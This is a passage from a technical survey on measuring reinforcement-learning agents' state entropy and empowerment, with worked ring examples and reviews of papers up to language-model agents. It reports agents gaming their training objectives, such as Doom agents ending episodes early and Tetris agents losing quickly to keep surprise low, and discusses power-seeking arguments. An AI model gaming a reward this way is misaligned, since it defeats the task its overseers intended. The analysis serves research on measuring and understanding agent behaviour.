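An agent with a continuous position never returns to exactly the same state, so counting needs bins, with all the arbitrariness they bring. Nearest-neighbour estimators avoid them. For each recorded state $x$, they find the distance $R_k(x)$ to the $k$-th nearest other record, and infer that the density is high where this distance is short. Suttle, Suresh and Nieto-Granda (2025), in *Behavioral Entropy-Guided Dataset Generation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard formulas for $n$ records in $d$ dimensions:

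$$\hat f(x) = \frac{k}{n\,V_d\,R_k(x)^d}, \qquad \hat h = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \hat f(x_i)$$

Here $V_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1, so the denominator is $n$ times the volume of the ball that just reaches the $k$-th neighbour. Suppose a robot leaves 100 records spread evenly along a two-metre track, and the fifth nearest neighbour is typically 5 centimetres away. Then five records lie within a 10-centimetre stretch, the estimated density is $5/(100 \times 0.1) = 0.5$ per metre, and the estimated entropy is the correct value of 1 bit.

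The raw estimate is biased when $k$ is fixed, but the correction is known for Shannon entropy. High dimension is harder to handle. Suttle and colleagues study *behavioral entropy*, which generalizes Shannon entropy by first distorting each probability the way people tend to over- or underweight small chances. One term in their error bound shrinks as $(k/n)^{2/d}$, apart from a logarithmic factor. With $k$ fixed, halving $(k/n)^{2/d}$ takes twice as much data in two dimensions, eleven times as much in seven and about 23,000 times as much in 29, the number of state variables in the four-legged robot.

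These guarantees also assume independent records. In a single run, a state's nearest neighbours may be the moments just before and after it, which makes the density look too high and the entropy too low. The method fails when an agent stops moving, which narrowing agents are especially likely to do. If a robot's position repeats exactly, the distance to its neighbours is 0, the estimated density is infinite, and the estimated entropy is minus infinity. Adding a little noise to the records makes the estimate finite, but its value then depends largely on the amount of noise.

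Another approach is to fit a model $p_\theta$ of the state distribution and average the *surprise*, $-\log p_\theta(s)$, over the states the agent visits. On states not used to fit the model, the average surprise equals the true entropy plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the true distribution from the model, so a poor model makes the estimate too high. *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) uses simple models. Its Tetris model treats each square of the board as full or empty independently of the others.

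On the ring, the same model would treat each cell as occupied with probability 1/8, independently of the rest, which ignores that the agent is in exactly one cell. The wanderer would then score $8 \times 0.544 = 4.35$ bits, more than the 3-bit maximum for a distribution over eight cells. The seeker would still score 0, so the entropy reduction would be 4.35 bits instead of 3. Entropy estimates from density models are best compared only within one environment and one model.

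### Pooled and within-episode entropy

Many environments reset, and the run between two resets is an *episode*. Suppose a seeker receives a new random target cell each episode, walks there and stays. Over many long episodes, its pooled visits cover the ring evenly and have 3 bits of entropy. Within any one episode, the entropy is 0 once it has arrived. Pooled entropy alone therefore can't distinguish this competent agent from the wanderer.

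The two numbers differ by a mutual information. If $E$ stands for the episode, then

$$H(S) = H(S \mid E) + I(S;E)$$

so pooled entropy is the average within-episode entropy plus whatever knowing the episode tells us about the state. For the retargeted seeker that information is all 3 bits. Over ten time steps from a random start, walk included, its within-episode entropy averages 0.91 bits.

Within-episode entropy alone is not enough, because the motionless agent of the previous section has the same pair of values. What separates them is the target. Pooling only the episodes that share a target leaves the seeker in one cell and the motionless agent spread over all eight:

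| Agent, over long episodes | All episodes pooled (bits) | Within an episode (bits) | Episodes with the same target pooled (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanderer, ignoring the target | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Seeker with a new target each episode | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent that never moves | 3 | 0 | 3 |

This works only if the researcher knows what varied between episodes. That is easy to record for a household robot that receives instructions, but it may not be for an agent that sets its own subgoals.

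An agent can also earn a high pooled score without moving around much. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* constructs a three-state environment in which every policy that maximizes the entropy of discounted state visits picks a state at random and stays there. The objective doesn't penalize this because it averages visits over runs.

### Agents trained to spread out

Most experiments that measure state entropy do so because the agent's reward depends on it. Training agents to maximize it goes back to Hazan and colleagues, whose method also shows why pooling matters. Gradient ascent on a single policy can get stuck because occupancy entropy is not concave in the policy, but their algorithm uses the fact that it is concave in the occupancy distribution. The algorithm repeatedly estimates the current distribution, rewards states in proportion to how much extra time there would raise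 the entropy, trains a new policy on that reward, and adds the policy to a mixture.

If the first policy is the seeker on the ring and a smoothing constant of 0.01 keeps the rewards finite, the reward is −1 in cell 0 and 4.6 in every other cell. The next policy therefore goes to other cells, the rewards change again, and the mixture gradually covers the ring. But an agent following the mixture picks one policy at the start of a run and uses it throughout. Eight policies that each walk to a different cell and stay there would make a nearly perfect mixture, even though each run would spend most of its time in one cell. Hazan and colleagues note that a single policy with the same discounted occupancy always exists, but their algorithm returns the mixture.

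Tests of the method used a pendulum, a car in a valley and a four-legged robot, with an agent that acted at random for comparison. Entropy rose steadily during training in all three. As more policies were added to the mixture, the robot reached more distinct positions in the same amount of time.

Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst (2026), in *Maximum-Entropy Exploration with Future State-Action Visitation Measures*, measured both kinds of entropy while training agents in grid mazes. They compared three rewards. The first encouraged varied actions, as in soft actor-critic, a widely used training method. The second encouraged an even spread of positions pooled over all starts. The third, their own, encouraged an even spread over the positions the agent would visit after its current one.

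In the mazes where pooled entropy changed much during training, the agent rewarded for it did best, with the future-position agent close behind and the varied-action agent far back. Within episodes, the future-position agent did best and the varied-action agent worst. In several other mazes, pooled entropy hardly moved, because the agent started in a random position and even a random policy looked well spread. Yet training still widened the visits within episodes there. (Strictly, the within-episode score fixes the starting state and pools runs that share it, so an agent that tosses a coin at the start to go left or right looks wider than any one of its runs.)

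Better coverage did not increase reward much. When Bolland and colleagues added the rewards for reaching a goal, some agents learned faster, but with the best settings, final performance did not differ significantly. They conclude that it is unclear which measure of exploration is best. They also found that learning became unstable when the discount factor was close to 1, which is unfortunate because long-run occupancy is usually the quantity of interest.

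Shannon entropy may not be the best measure of spread for exploration to maximize. Suttle and colleagues had simulated robots explore under different entropy objectives, then trained other agents on the recorded data alone. In every task, agents trained on data from behavioral-entropy exploration did better than those trained on data from Shannon-entropy exploration. Some of that advantage may come from having more settings to choose from, since behavioral entropy has an adjustable parameter and Shannon entropy doesn't.

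### Agents trained to avoid surprise

Berseth and colleagues instead gave agents only one reward, $\log p_\theta(s)$ for each state $s$ they reach, where $p_\theta$ is a model fitted to the states seen so far in the same episode. Familiar states therefore earn more, and the agent does best by keeping its state distribution narrow.

A surprise-minimizing agent could just stand still in a world where nothing happens by itself, so the researchers chose worlds that grow disorderly without intervention. In a small version of Tetris, pieces keep falling whatever the player does, and a full board is unfamiliar to the agent. The agent learned to clear rows and played almost perfectly without dying, matching an agent trained on the game's own reward. In the shooting game Doom it learned to dodge fireballs, and a simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff. Agents rewarded for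 novelty instead built increasingly varied piles of blocks in Tetris and jumped off the cliff in the humanoid task.

The researchers also estimated the entropy reached by three kinds of agent in these and other games:

| Game | Novelty-seeking | Random | Surprise-minimizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 18.6 | 17.1 | 5.2 |
| Doom, taking cover | −4.7 | −5.9 | −13.2 |
| Doom, defending a line | 19.6 | 19.9 | −23.4 |
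| Assault | 193.1 | 181.8 | 124.9 |
| Space Invaders | 208.4 | 206.5 | 196.3 |
| Carnival | 151.2 | 130.8 | 107.7 |
| River Raid | 264.4 | 269.1 | 274.9 |
| Gravitar | 198.6 | 167.8 | 141.3 |
| Berzerk | 197.2 | 180.0 | 177.1 |

These values are averages over three training runs. Because they come from fitted densities, they can be negative and are only comparable within a row. In Tetris and Doom, a random agent already has about as much entropy as a novelty-seeking one, so entropy has little room to rise but can still fall. In Gravitar, it has room to do either. In River Raid, the agent trained to lower its entropy ended up with slightly more than the random agent, so a policy's objective does not reliably predict the occupancy it produces.

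Agents could also achieve low entropy without being competent. In Doom, they learned to end the episode as soon as possible because this returned them to a familiar starting state, so the researchers had to make the player invulnerable during training. In Tetris, stacking pieces in one tower and losing quickly also kept entropy low. The researchers fixed this by resetting the board after a loss but continuing the episode, so that the agent could not avoid the resulting disorder. A measurement that stops when the agent dies would likewise score an agent that loses quickly as a strong optimizer.

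An agent may also have to visit a wider range of states before it can narrow that range. In another test, enemies chase the agent through a building with a safe room at the far end, and the doors move each episode. The trained agent searched for the doors, which exposed it to more surprise early on and much less afterwards. It learned to do this only when the researchers added a bonus for exploring. If they had measured only the first part of the episode, the agent would have seemed to be widening its range of states rather than narrowing it.

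### Narrowing under ordinary rewards

The agents above learned to raise or lower entropy on purpose, so they provide limited evidence about what happens when an agent pursues some other reward. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence. It tracks average surprise throughout training for several agents, including one trained only on the task's reward, and compares them with a random agent.

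In three simplified Atari games, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Asterix, the reward-trained agent ended with about the same entropy as the random agent, so by this measure learning to play had not narrowed its states. This is plausibly because new enemies keep appearing in these games, so an agent that plays well keeps facing different situations. The reward-trained agents of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, by contrast, had environments with a safe spot or a steady supply of food, and stayed close to it. Whether ordinary training narrows an agent's states seems to depend heavily on where the reward is.

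The training curves warrant caution for two reasons. Average surprise treats every feature of the screen as independent, so it includes the movements of enemies and scenery along with the agent's own. The training method also began with entirely random actions and, in these games, reduced their share to 1% over the first half of training. A fall in entropy during that period would partly reflect this planned reduction in randomness.

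The main purpose of the study was an agent that decides for itself whether to seek or avoid surprise. At the start of each episode it picks one of the two objectives, and afterwards it scores the choice by how far the entropy ended up from a random agent's:

$$f = \left|\frac{H_{\text{agent}} - H_{\text{random}}}{H_{\text{random}}}\right|$$

Hugessen and colleagues argue that a random agent cannot respond to what it observes, so a large difference must come from control. The measure treats widening and narrowing alike, which makes sense if the question is about influence. But on the ring, the patroller scores 0 even though it chooses every step, and an agent that starts in cell 0 and always stays put scores the maximum of 1 without needing to know where it is.

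The choice worked well in the worlds built to test it. In a static maze, the adaptive agent learned to seek surprise and found the goal, whereas an agent that always avoided surprise stood still. In a large field of randomly moving butterflies, which disappear when caught, the adaptive agent learned to avoid surprise and caught more than half of them.

Changing the number of butterflies changed the random baseline and reversed the result, though the agent's design stayed the same. When the field was crowded, a random agent ran into most of the butterflies, so the baseline entropy was already low. The adaptive agent could then differ most from the baseline by avoiding butterflies, and it did. At medium densities, it wavered between the two objectives.

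### Occupying future paths

An agent can look purposeful without being trained to reach anything. The maximum occupancy principle of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues has no external reward, and values a state by the variety of actions and outcomes that lie ahead of it:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\alpha H(A \mid s_t) + \beta H(S' \mid s_t, a_t)\big)\,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

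The first term measures the randomness of the agent's choice of action, the second measures the randomness of the next state given that choice, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are their weights. With $\beta = 0$ and predictable outcomes, the best policy takes each action with a probability proportional to $e^{\gamma V(s')/\alpha}$, where $s'$ is the state that action leads to.

On the ordinary ring all cells are equally good, so this agent is the same as the wanderer. If cell 4 becomes a pit where the only available action is to stay, that cell is worth 0 because it has no variety ahead of it. Solving the equations with $\alpha = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$ gives the other cells values between 9.8 and 10.6 nats. In the cells next to the pit, the agent steps away with probability 0.62, stays with probability 0.38, and falls in about once in 18,000 choices.

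From a random cell outside the pit, the wanderer falls in after 18 steps on average, and its long-run occupancy entropy is 0. While it survives, the occupancy-maximizing agent spreads over the other seven cells with an entropy of 2.61 bits, so its entropy reduction against a random baseline is −2.61 bits. Anyone using narrowing as the sign of purpose would wrongly pick the wanderer.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues found similar behaviour in more complex worlds. In a four-room world, the occupancy agent visited every location unless food was very poor, but when its energy ran low it headed for food with little or no randomness. A reward-maximizing agent with the same average survival stayed beside one food source most of the time. When controlling a cart with a hinged pole, the occupancy agent swung the pole from side to side within the permitted angles, while an agent rewarded for survival kept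 it nearly upright. A four-legged robot that started with little energy walked straight to its food, then wandered in all directions.

In *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, Kiefer (2025) argues that these agents look goal-directed because the way the model divides the world into actions and states already contains a survival instinct. The pit example supports this argument. If the pit offers the same three actions as any other cell but none of them has any effect, the agent can choose among them at random forever. The pit is then worth as much as every other cell (10.99 nats), and the agent steps in with probability 1/3. The pit is just as inescapable as before, and only the list of available actions has changed.

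The food-seeking depends on the decision to model death as removing an animal's options, as well as on the objective of variety. The behaviour is still real, because death does remove those options and including this fact makes the model more accurate.

The other term also causes a problem, because it makes the agent value unpredictable outcomes when $\beta$ is above 0. In the four-room world, the agent could be drawn to a room that moved it at random. More far-sighted agents spent less time there because they could not reliably reach food from it.

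### Varied actions and narrow states

Action entropy (the policy entropy of the first section) is not a substitute for state entropy, even though the maximum occupancy principle can use action entropy alone. The patroller's actions are fixed, yet it visits a wide range of states. Conversely, an agent that acts at random in the drain has 1.58 bits of action entropy and 0 bits of occupancy entropy.

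Rewarding varied actions can even drive an agent into a dead end, as Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, demonstrate. In their smallest example, an agent first chooses between a good state and a bad one, and then takes another action from a continuous range of length 2. In the good state, actions in a narrow band of length 0.2 earn 1 and all others cost 20. In the bad state everything costs 1. With action entropy added to the reward at full weight, and leaving out discounting, the two states are worth about

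$$\ln 0.2 + 1 = -0.61 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \ln 2 - 1 = -0.31$$

so the agent prefers the bad state, where it can act as randomly as it likes because nothing it does matters. Soft actor-critic did learn to choose the bad state, while a common method that does not maximize action entropy chose the good one. The same happened with a simulated four-rotor drone. Soft actor-critic learned to follow a path under simplified physics but always failed under realistic physics, which the other method could handle. Flying well often leaves only a narrow range of workable actions, and a bonus for varied actions pulls the agent out of that range.

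The distinction matters for language models because researchers widely report that the models' action entropy collapses during reinforcement learning. An action here is the choice of the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the model becomes nearly certain of that choice at most points in a reply. If the state is the text so far, this narrows the states a model reaches from a given prompt, because the entropy of a whole reply is the sum of the average entropies of its tokens. A 500-token reply with an average of 0.5 bits per token has 250 bits of entropy. If training cuts the average to 0.05 bits, 25 bits remain, equivalent to about 34 million equally likely replies. Pooling the states from different prompts adds the variety of the prompts themselves.

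When a language model acts as an agent that edits files or uses websites, the relevant state is usually the state of those files and websites, and its entropy is much less closely related to token entropy. For example, ten differently worded commands that list a folder's contents all leave the files in the same state. A model that has become nearly deterministic can still visit many states if its tasks vary or its actions return unpredictable results. Even measuring those states directly may be of limited use, since visitation entropy failed to rank language-model agents in a test described in a later section.

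## Computing how much actions can change what comes next

*Empowerment* can distinguish the seeker from the drain, which occupancy entropy cannot do. It is the maximum information an agent's actions could carry about later states, so it depends on where the agent is and how its environment works, not on which actions the agent then takes.

### Actions as a channel

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, took the definition from the theory of communication. A *channel* turns an input into an output, perhaps with some noise, as a telephone line does. Its *capacity* is the largest mutual information between input and output over all ways of choosing the inputs. For empowerment, the input is a sequence of $n$ actions and the output is the state that follows the last one:

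$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_0,\dots,a_{n-1})} I(A_0,\dots,A_{n-1};\,S_n \mid S_0 = s)$$

This is easy to compute when every action sequence leads to one definite state. The actions then leave no uncertainty about the final state, so the mutual information is simply the entropy of that state, which is largest when all reachable states are equally likely. Empowerment is therefore the logarithm of the number of reachable states. On the ring it is the same in every cell:

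| Steps | Action sequences | Cells within reach | Empowerment (bits) | Information if all sequences are equally likely (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 9 | 5 | 2.32 | 2.20 |
| 3 | 27 | 7 | 2.81 | 2.53 |
| 4 | 81 | 8 | 3 | 2.72 |

The last column falls short because many sequences end near the start. Of the nine two-step sequences, three bring the agent back to its starting cell and one takes it two cells clockwise. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) shows that the best distribution divides each sequence's weight by the number of sequences that end in the same place. In the drain, all sequences from a given cell end in the same place, so empowerment is $\log_2 1 = 0$ at every horizon.

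The condition on the current state is essential. Suppose the agent in the drain picks its actions by the seeker's rule. Over uniformly random starts, its action and its next cell have 0.81 bits of mutual information, because both depend on the current cell. With the current cell fixed, this falls to 0. For the same reason, *Empowerment*, an introduction to the subject by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), requires the actions to be interventions, set independently of anything else that might affect the outcome.

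Klyubin and colleagues measured the output at the agent's sensors, so their measure excludes control that the agent cannot perceive. If an agent on the ring could sense only whether it was in cell 0, its one-step empowerment would be 1 bit in cells 7, 0 and 1 and 0 bits in the other cells. Measuring at the sensors is reasonable for a theory of what an animal or robot should want. An outside observer worried about an agent's influence would do better to use the state of the environment, since an agent can have effects that it never notices.

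### Exact values in small environments

When actions have uncertain outcomes, counting reachable states no longer works. The standard method is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which Salge and colleagues describe for empowerment. It treats each action sequence as a single action and gradually shifts probability towards the actions with the most distinctive outcomes:

1. Start with any distribution $p(a)$ that gives every action some probability. An action that starts at 0 stays there.
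2. Score each action by the Kullback-Leibler divergence of its outcomes from the average outcomes:
$$d(a) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\log_2\frac{p(s' \mid s,a)}{\sum_{a'} p(a')\,p(s' \mid s,a')}$$
3. Multiply each probability by $2^{d(a)}$ and rescale them to add up to 1.
4. Recompute the scores. Their average under the new distribution is the current estimate of empowerment. Repeat until it stops changing.

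Suppose that on a slippery ring an anticlockwise step fails half the time and leaves the agent where it was. Staying and stepping clockwise always work. One round of the algorithm gets very close to the answer:

| | Clockwise | Stay | Anticlockwise | Estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probabilities | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | |
| Scores | 1.58 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.126 |
| Probabilities after one round | 0.446 | 0.297 | 0.257 | |
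| Scores | 1.17 | 1.23 | 1.10 | 1.167 |
| Final probabilities | 0.444 | 0.333 | 0.222 | |
| Scores | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.170 |

The clockwise step gains probability because nothing else produces its outcome, and the unreliable step loses some. At the optimum all three scores are equal. The true value is always between the average score and the highest one, so after one round we know it is between 1.167 and 1.232 bits.

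The algorithm needs the exact probability of every outcome, and the amount of computation grows exponentially with the horizon. An agent with five actions has 3,125 possible five-step sequences and almost ten million ten-step sequences.

### Estimates in large environments

Mohamed and Rezende avoid the enumeration by writing mutual information the other way round, as the uncertainty about the actions minus the uncertainty that remains after seeing the result. They train a neural network, the decoder $q$, to guess which actions led from one state to another. Any decoder gives a lower bound:

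$$I(A;S' \mid s) \;\ge\; H(A \mid s) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 q(A \mid s,S')\right]$$

The bound is lower than the true value by the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true action probabilities and the decoder's guesses. On the ordinary ring, with all actions equally likely, a perfect decoder gives the true one-step value of 1.58 bits. A decoder that assigns the right action a probability of 0.9 gives 1.43 bits, and one that assigns every action the same probability gives 0.

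Training alternates between two steps. The decoder first learns to identify actions from their recorded results by supervised learning. The distribution over action sequences then shifts towards sequences the decoder can identify, and another network learns to output the resulting estimate for each state.

Mohamed and Rezende tested the method in rooms with at most 400 states, where they could also compute exact values with Blahut-Arimoto. Their networks saw only images of the room. In a world of two rooms, the estimates had a correlation of 1.00 with the exact values and an $R^2$ of 0.90, which suggests that the ranking of positions was nearly perfect but the values were somewhat inaccurate. The ranking is enough for an agent looking for the best position, but measuring how many bits of control an agent has requires accurate values. An estimate of 0 could mean either that the agent has no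 control or that the decoder is bad.

Counting errs in the opposite direction, giving estimates that are too high. Suppose a floor moves the agent to one of three cells at random, whichever action it takes. With 20 records from one starting cell and all three actions in use, the approximation used earlier for entropy predicts that the estimated mutual information will average about 0.14 bits, although the true value is 0. Maximizing over action distributions increases the error, because it gives more weight to actions whose recorded outcomes differ by chance. Shuffling the actions among the records and recomputing shows how large a score chance alone produces.

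More data helps with all of this, but only slowly when the true value is large. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any method that returns a lower bound and is right at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution of the data. They prove that with $N \ge 50$ independent samples, the bound it returns is, with probability at least 0.96, no more than

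$$2\ln N + 5 \text{ nats}$$

A million samples can therefore guarantee at most about 47 bits of mutual information, and each doubling of the data raises that limit by two bits. Guaranteeing 100 bits would take at least 90 trillion samples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) describes the same problem in terms of sample size, which must grow exponentially with the mutual information.

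The proof relies on the fact that a sample without repeats gives little information about how many outcomes are possible. If we draw 10,000 records from 500 million equally likely outcomes, there is a 90% chance that none repeats, so the result looks like a sample from an infinite set. But 500 million outcomes have only 29 bits of entropy, and mutual information cannot exceed entropy, so a method that estimated more than 29 bits from this sample would be wrong for the finite set.

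For a robot with five possible actions, the limit does not matter for a single step, because the true value cannot exceed 2.32 bits. It matters for long action sequences and for agents whose actions are whole passages of text, which can have hundreds of bits of entropy. McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating the two entropies separately and subtracting one from the other. This can produce realistic large values, but there is no way to know in advance whether they are too high or too low.

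### Control an agent has and control it uses

*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a research agenda, points out that empowerment is a property of a state, the environment's dynamics and the available actions, not of the policy. The common description of empowerment as an agent's control over its future blurs this distinction. The wanderer, the seeker and the patroller all have a one-step empowerment of 1.58 bits because they move on the same ring.

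To describe a policy, we drop the maximum and use the actions the agent actually takes. The result is *effective empowerment*:

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[I(A;S' \mid S=s)\right]$$

where the agent picks $A$ by its policy $\pi$, and the average is over the states it visits. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, trace the distinction to a 2011 thesis by Philippe Capdepuy and illustrate it with a hiker. The peak of a mountain has high empowerment because many trails lead down from it. A hiker who climbs to the peak and stays there has many options but uses none of them, while one who sets off down a different trail each day is using them.

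Other papers replace the next state with one further ahead. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) uses a state at a random future time. A later section covers its estimator.

As the horizon grows, the information that an agent's first action carries about its later position can fall while its empowerment rises. The wanderer's first action carries 1.58 bits about its position after one step, 0.61 bits after two and 0.33 after three, because its later random steps also change its position. Over the same horizons, its empowerment rises from 1.58 bits to 2.81.

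Effective empowerment also has a ceiling that follows in one line from the definition of mutual information:

$$I(A;S' \mid S=s) = H(A \mid S=s) - H(A \mid S', S=s) \;\le\; H(A \mid S=s)$$

The subtracted term is an entropy of discrete actions, so it cannot be negative. Effective empowerment therefore never exceeds the average entropy of the agent's action given the state. For a deterministic policy that entropy is 0, so its effective empowerment is 0 in every environment and at every horizon.

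| System | One-step empowerment (bits) | One-step effective empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Wanderer | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Seeker | 1.58 | 0 |
| Patroller | 1.58 | 0 |
| Drain | 0 | 0 |

Empowerment separates the drain from the other three systems but does not separate those three from each other. Effective empowerment separates only the wanderer, the one system that isn't trying to get anywhere, and gives the seeker the same score as the drain.

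Even an agent built to seek empowerment can score 0. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) notes that standard empowerment controllers use one distribution of actions to probe what is possible and another to act. Mohamed and Rezende's agents, for example, evaluate many random sequences internally but then take the action with the best expected result, so their policy is deterministic except when actions tie.

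### Why a better optimizer can score lower

The zero result is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use effective empowerment as a measure of optimization strength. Pursuing a goal well usually means that only a few actions are acceptable in each state, and the ceiling falls as the choice narrows. Consider a seeker that makes mistakes, taking each of the two wrong actions equally often:

| Chance of a wrong action | Long-run share of time in cell 0 | Effective empowerment (bits) |
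|---|---|---|
| 2/3 (the wanderer) | 12.5% | 1.58 |
| 1/2 | 35% | 1.50 |
| 0.1 | 89% | 0.57 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 0.09 |
| 0 (the seeker) | 100% | 0 |

The better the agent gets at reaching cell 0 and staying there, the lower it scores.

Real agents often keep some randomness, so they don't score exactly 0, but their score then depends heavily on how much randomness is left. The training schedule of the Atari agents cut the share of random actions to 1%. On the ring, that schedule alone would lower the score of an agent that otherwise acts like the seeker from 1.58 bits to less than 0.1. Dividing the score by the action entropy helps a little, because the ratio shows whether the agent's choices affect the environment. The ratio is 1 for the wanderer and for every mistaken seeker in the table, and 0 for an agent that acts at random in the drain, but it is still undefined for the perfect seeker.

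A better reply is that useful agents receive varying goals, as the retargeted seeker of the previous section does. An observer who knows its starting cell but not its target sees it step clockwise half the time, step anticlockwise three-eighths of the time and stay put one-eighth of the time. Its first action therefore carries 1.41 bits about the next cell. But if we count the target as part of the state, the policy is deterministic again and the score returns to 0. So the 1.41 bits come from the variety of the targets, which the researcher chose.

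Measuring the influence of the goal itself makes more sense. Some recent work does something similar by using a *skill*, a setting that selects one of the agent's policies, as the channel's input instead of the action. Ji and colleagues define both kinds of empowerment this way. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) also uses skills, and compares its method with others that estimate the information in single actions.

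On the ring, the input is the target cell and the output is the agent's position four steps later. The retargeted seeker scores 3 bits because it always reaches its target in time. The wanderer scores 0 because it ignores its target, and any agent in the drain also scores 0. This measure is much closer to what people mean by competent control, but it requires a researcher who can set the agent's goals. It also gives 0 to an agent that ignores every instruction and walks to cell 0, even though an agent with a fixed goal of its own may be the one a safety researcher most wants to detect.

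### Whether trained agents move towards empowerment

If having more options helps with most goals, agents trained on ordinary rewards might move towards states with high empowerment even when they aren't rewarded for it. There is little direct evidence on whether this happens.

Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*. They compared adults, children and trained agents in Crafter, a game like Minecraft in which players gather materials, build tools and try to stay alive. One group of agents received rewards only for in-game achievements and changes in health. Two others received rewards for novelty or for varied states. No agents received rewards for empowerment, but it rose steadily in every group, while entropy rose quickly and then levelled off. The achievement-trained agents ended with about as much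 empowerment as the novelty-seeking ones, and adults had more than any agent.

This does not show that the agents moved to more powerful positions. Lidayan and colleagues estimated one-step empowerment from all the transitions a player had experienced so far and added it up over all states. They treated untried actions as having random results, which counts as almost no control. The total therefore tends to rise as a player tries more actions, even if the player's typical position stays the same. This makes the total a good measure of how much control a player has discovered. A test of whether agents move to more powerful positions would use a single fixed model of the game to compare the average empowerment of the states visited early and late in training.

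*Evaluating Agents without Rewards* (2020) computed several such measures for agents after training. The agents with the highest task reward always came from the groups that combined that reward with a novelty bonus, but the agent with the highest empowerment varied by environment. This is weak evidence against a simple rule that successful agents are the most empowered.

There is some theoretical reason to expect a link. Ji and colleagues prove that high-empowerment states are central, meaning that an agent's skills lead from those states to very different distributions of future states. In one of their grids, a key at the end of a hallway opens other areas, and the empowerment-seeking agent fetches the key before going to the middle. They also study the case where there are finitely many states and the rewards are random and favour no state in advance. They show that the information an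 agent's skills carry then sets a minimum for how well the agent can do by picking the best skill after learning the reward.

Despite the minimum, a position with more empowerment can be worth less to the agent. Suppose one position offers two outcomes, either of which the agent can reach for certain. Another offers three, each of which the agent reaches on 80% of attempts, with misses split evenly between the other two. The first position has 1 bit of empowerment and the second has 0.66. But if the value of each outcome is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution, and the agent learns the values before choosing, its expected value is 0.56 from the first position and 0.59 from the second. Ji and colleagues give a similar example, and prove that in continuous environments empowerment can be unlimited while the benefit for smoothly varying rewards is arbitrarily small, since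 an agent can have many distinguishable futures that are all worth about the same.

A known reward can also lead an agent to lose empowerment. If the only reward on the ring were in an inescapable pit, a well-trained agent would walk into the pit and end with no empowerment.

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, make a much stronger claim. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and picks the action with the highest expected reward, and Self-AIXI, a version that learns by predicting its own actions. They split a variational form of empowerment into two parts:

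$$\text{variational empowerment} = -\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*_i\,\|\,\zeta_i) + I$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy, $\zeta$ is the agent's current prediction of its own behaviour, the sum runs over the steps ahead, and $I$ is the information that actions carry about the future. As the agent learns, $\zeta$ approaches $\pi^*$ and the divergence shrinks to 0. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that a universal agent maximizes empowerment, and that power-seeking can therefore arise from an intrinsic drive as well as because power helps earn reward.

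The algebra does not support that conclusion. Learning improves the first term, which measures how well the agent predicts the optimal policy, not how many options it has. If $I$ is a channel capacity, it depends on the agent's position, and better self-prediction does not change it. If $I$ is the information in the optimal policy's own actions, it is 0 whenever that policy is deterministic. A learner that learns to imitate the seeker perfectly would "maximize" its variational empowerment at 0 bits, standing in cell 0. Hayashi and Takahashi report no experiments, and they assume that computation is unlimited and that the true environment is among those the agent considers. Universal agents may still seek power, but arguing this would require showing that the optimal policy leads to states with high empowerment, which depends on the reward.

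## Testing the measures on language-model agents

On the ring, effective empowerment falls as an agent gets better at reaching a fixed goal, but Song and colleagues found that it usually rises with performance in language-model agents. These agents read a text description of their situation, write an action, such as clicking a link, and then read the result. The researchers wanted to measure capability without writing and grading tasks, so they tested whether effective empowerment correlated with the rewards the agents earned. They also tested several simpler measures, including occupancy entropy, which they call visitation entropy.

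### Scoring the future with and without the action

Two web pages rarely have exactly the same text, so counting transitions between them is hopeless. The researchers' method, EELMA (short for Estimating Empowerment of Language Model Agents), compares the pages' content instead. It learns from recorded runs in four steps:

1. Take a state $s$, the action $a$ that followed, and a state $s_+$ from a random number of steps later in the same run. Nearby states are more likely to be picked than distant ones.
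2. Turn each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A ready-made language model produces the embedding, and a small trained network shortens it to 32 numbers.
3. Train networks to pick the true later state out of a batch of 256 candidates, once from the current state alone and once from the current state and the action. Each version gives every candidate a score.
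4. Subtract the state-only score of the true later state from its state-and-action score, and average the difference over the records.

With perfect training, the difference between the scores is

$$\log_2\frac{P(s_+\mid s,a)}{P(s_+)}-\log_2\frac{P(s_+\mid s)}{P(s_+)}=\log_2\frac{P(s_+\mid s,a)}{P(s_+\mid s)}$$

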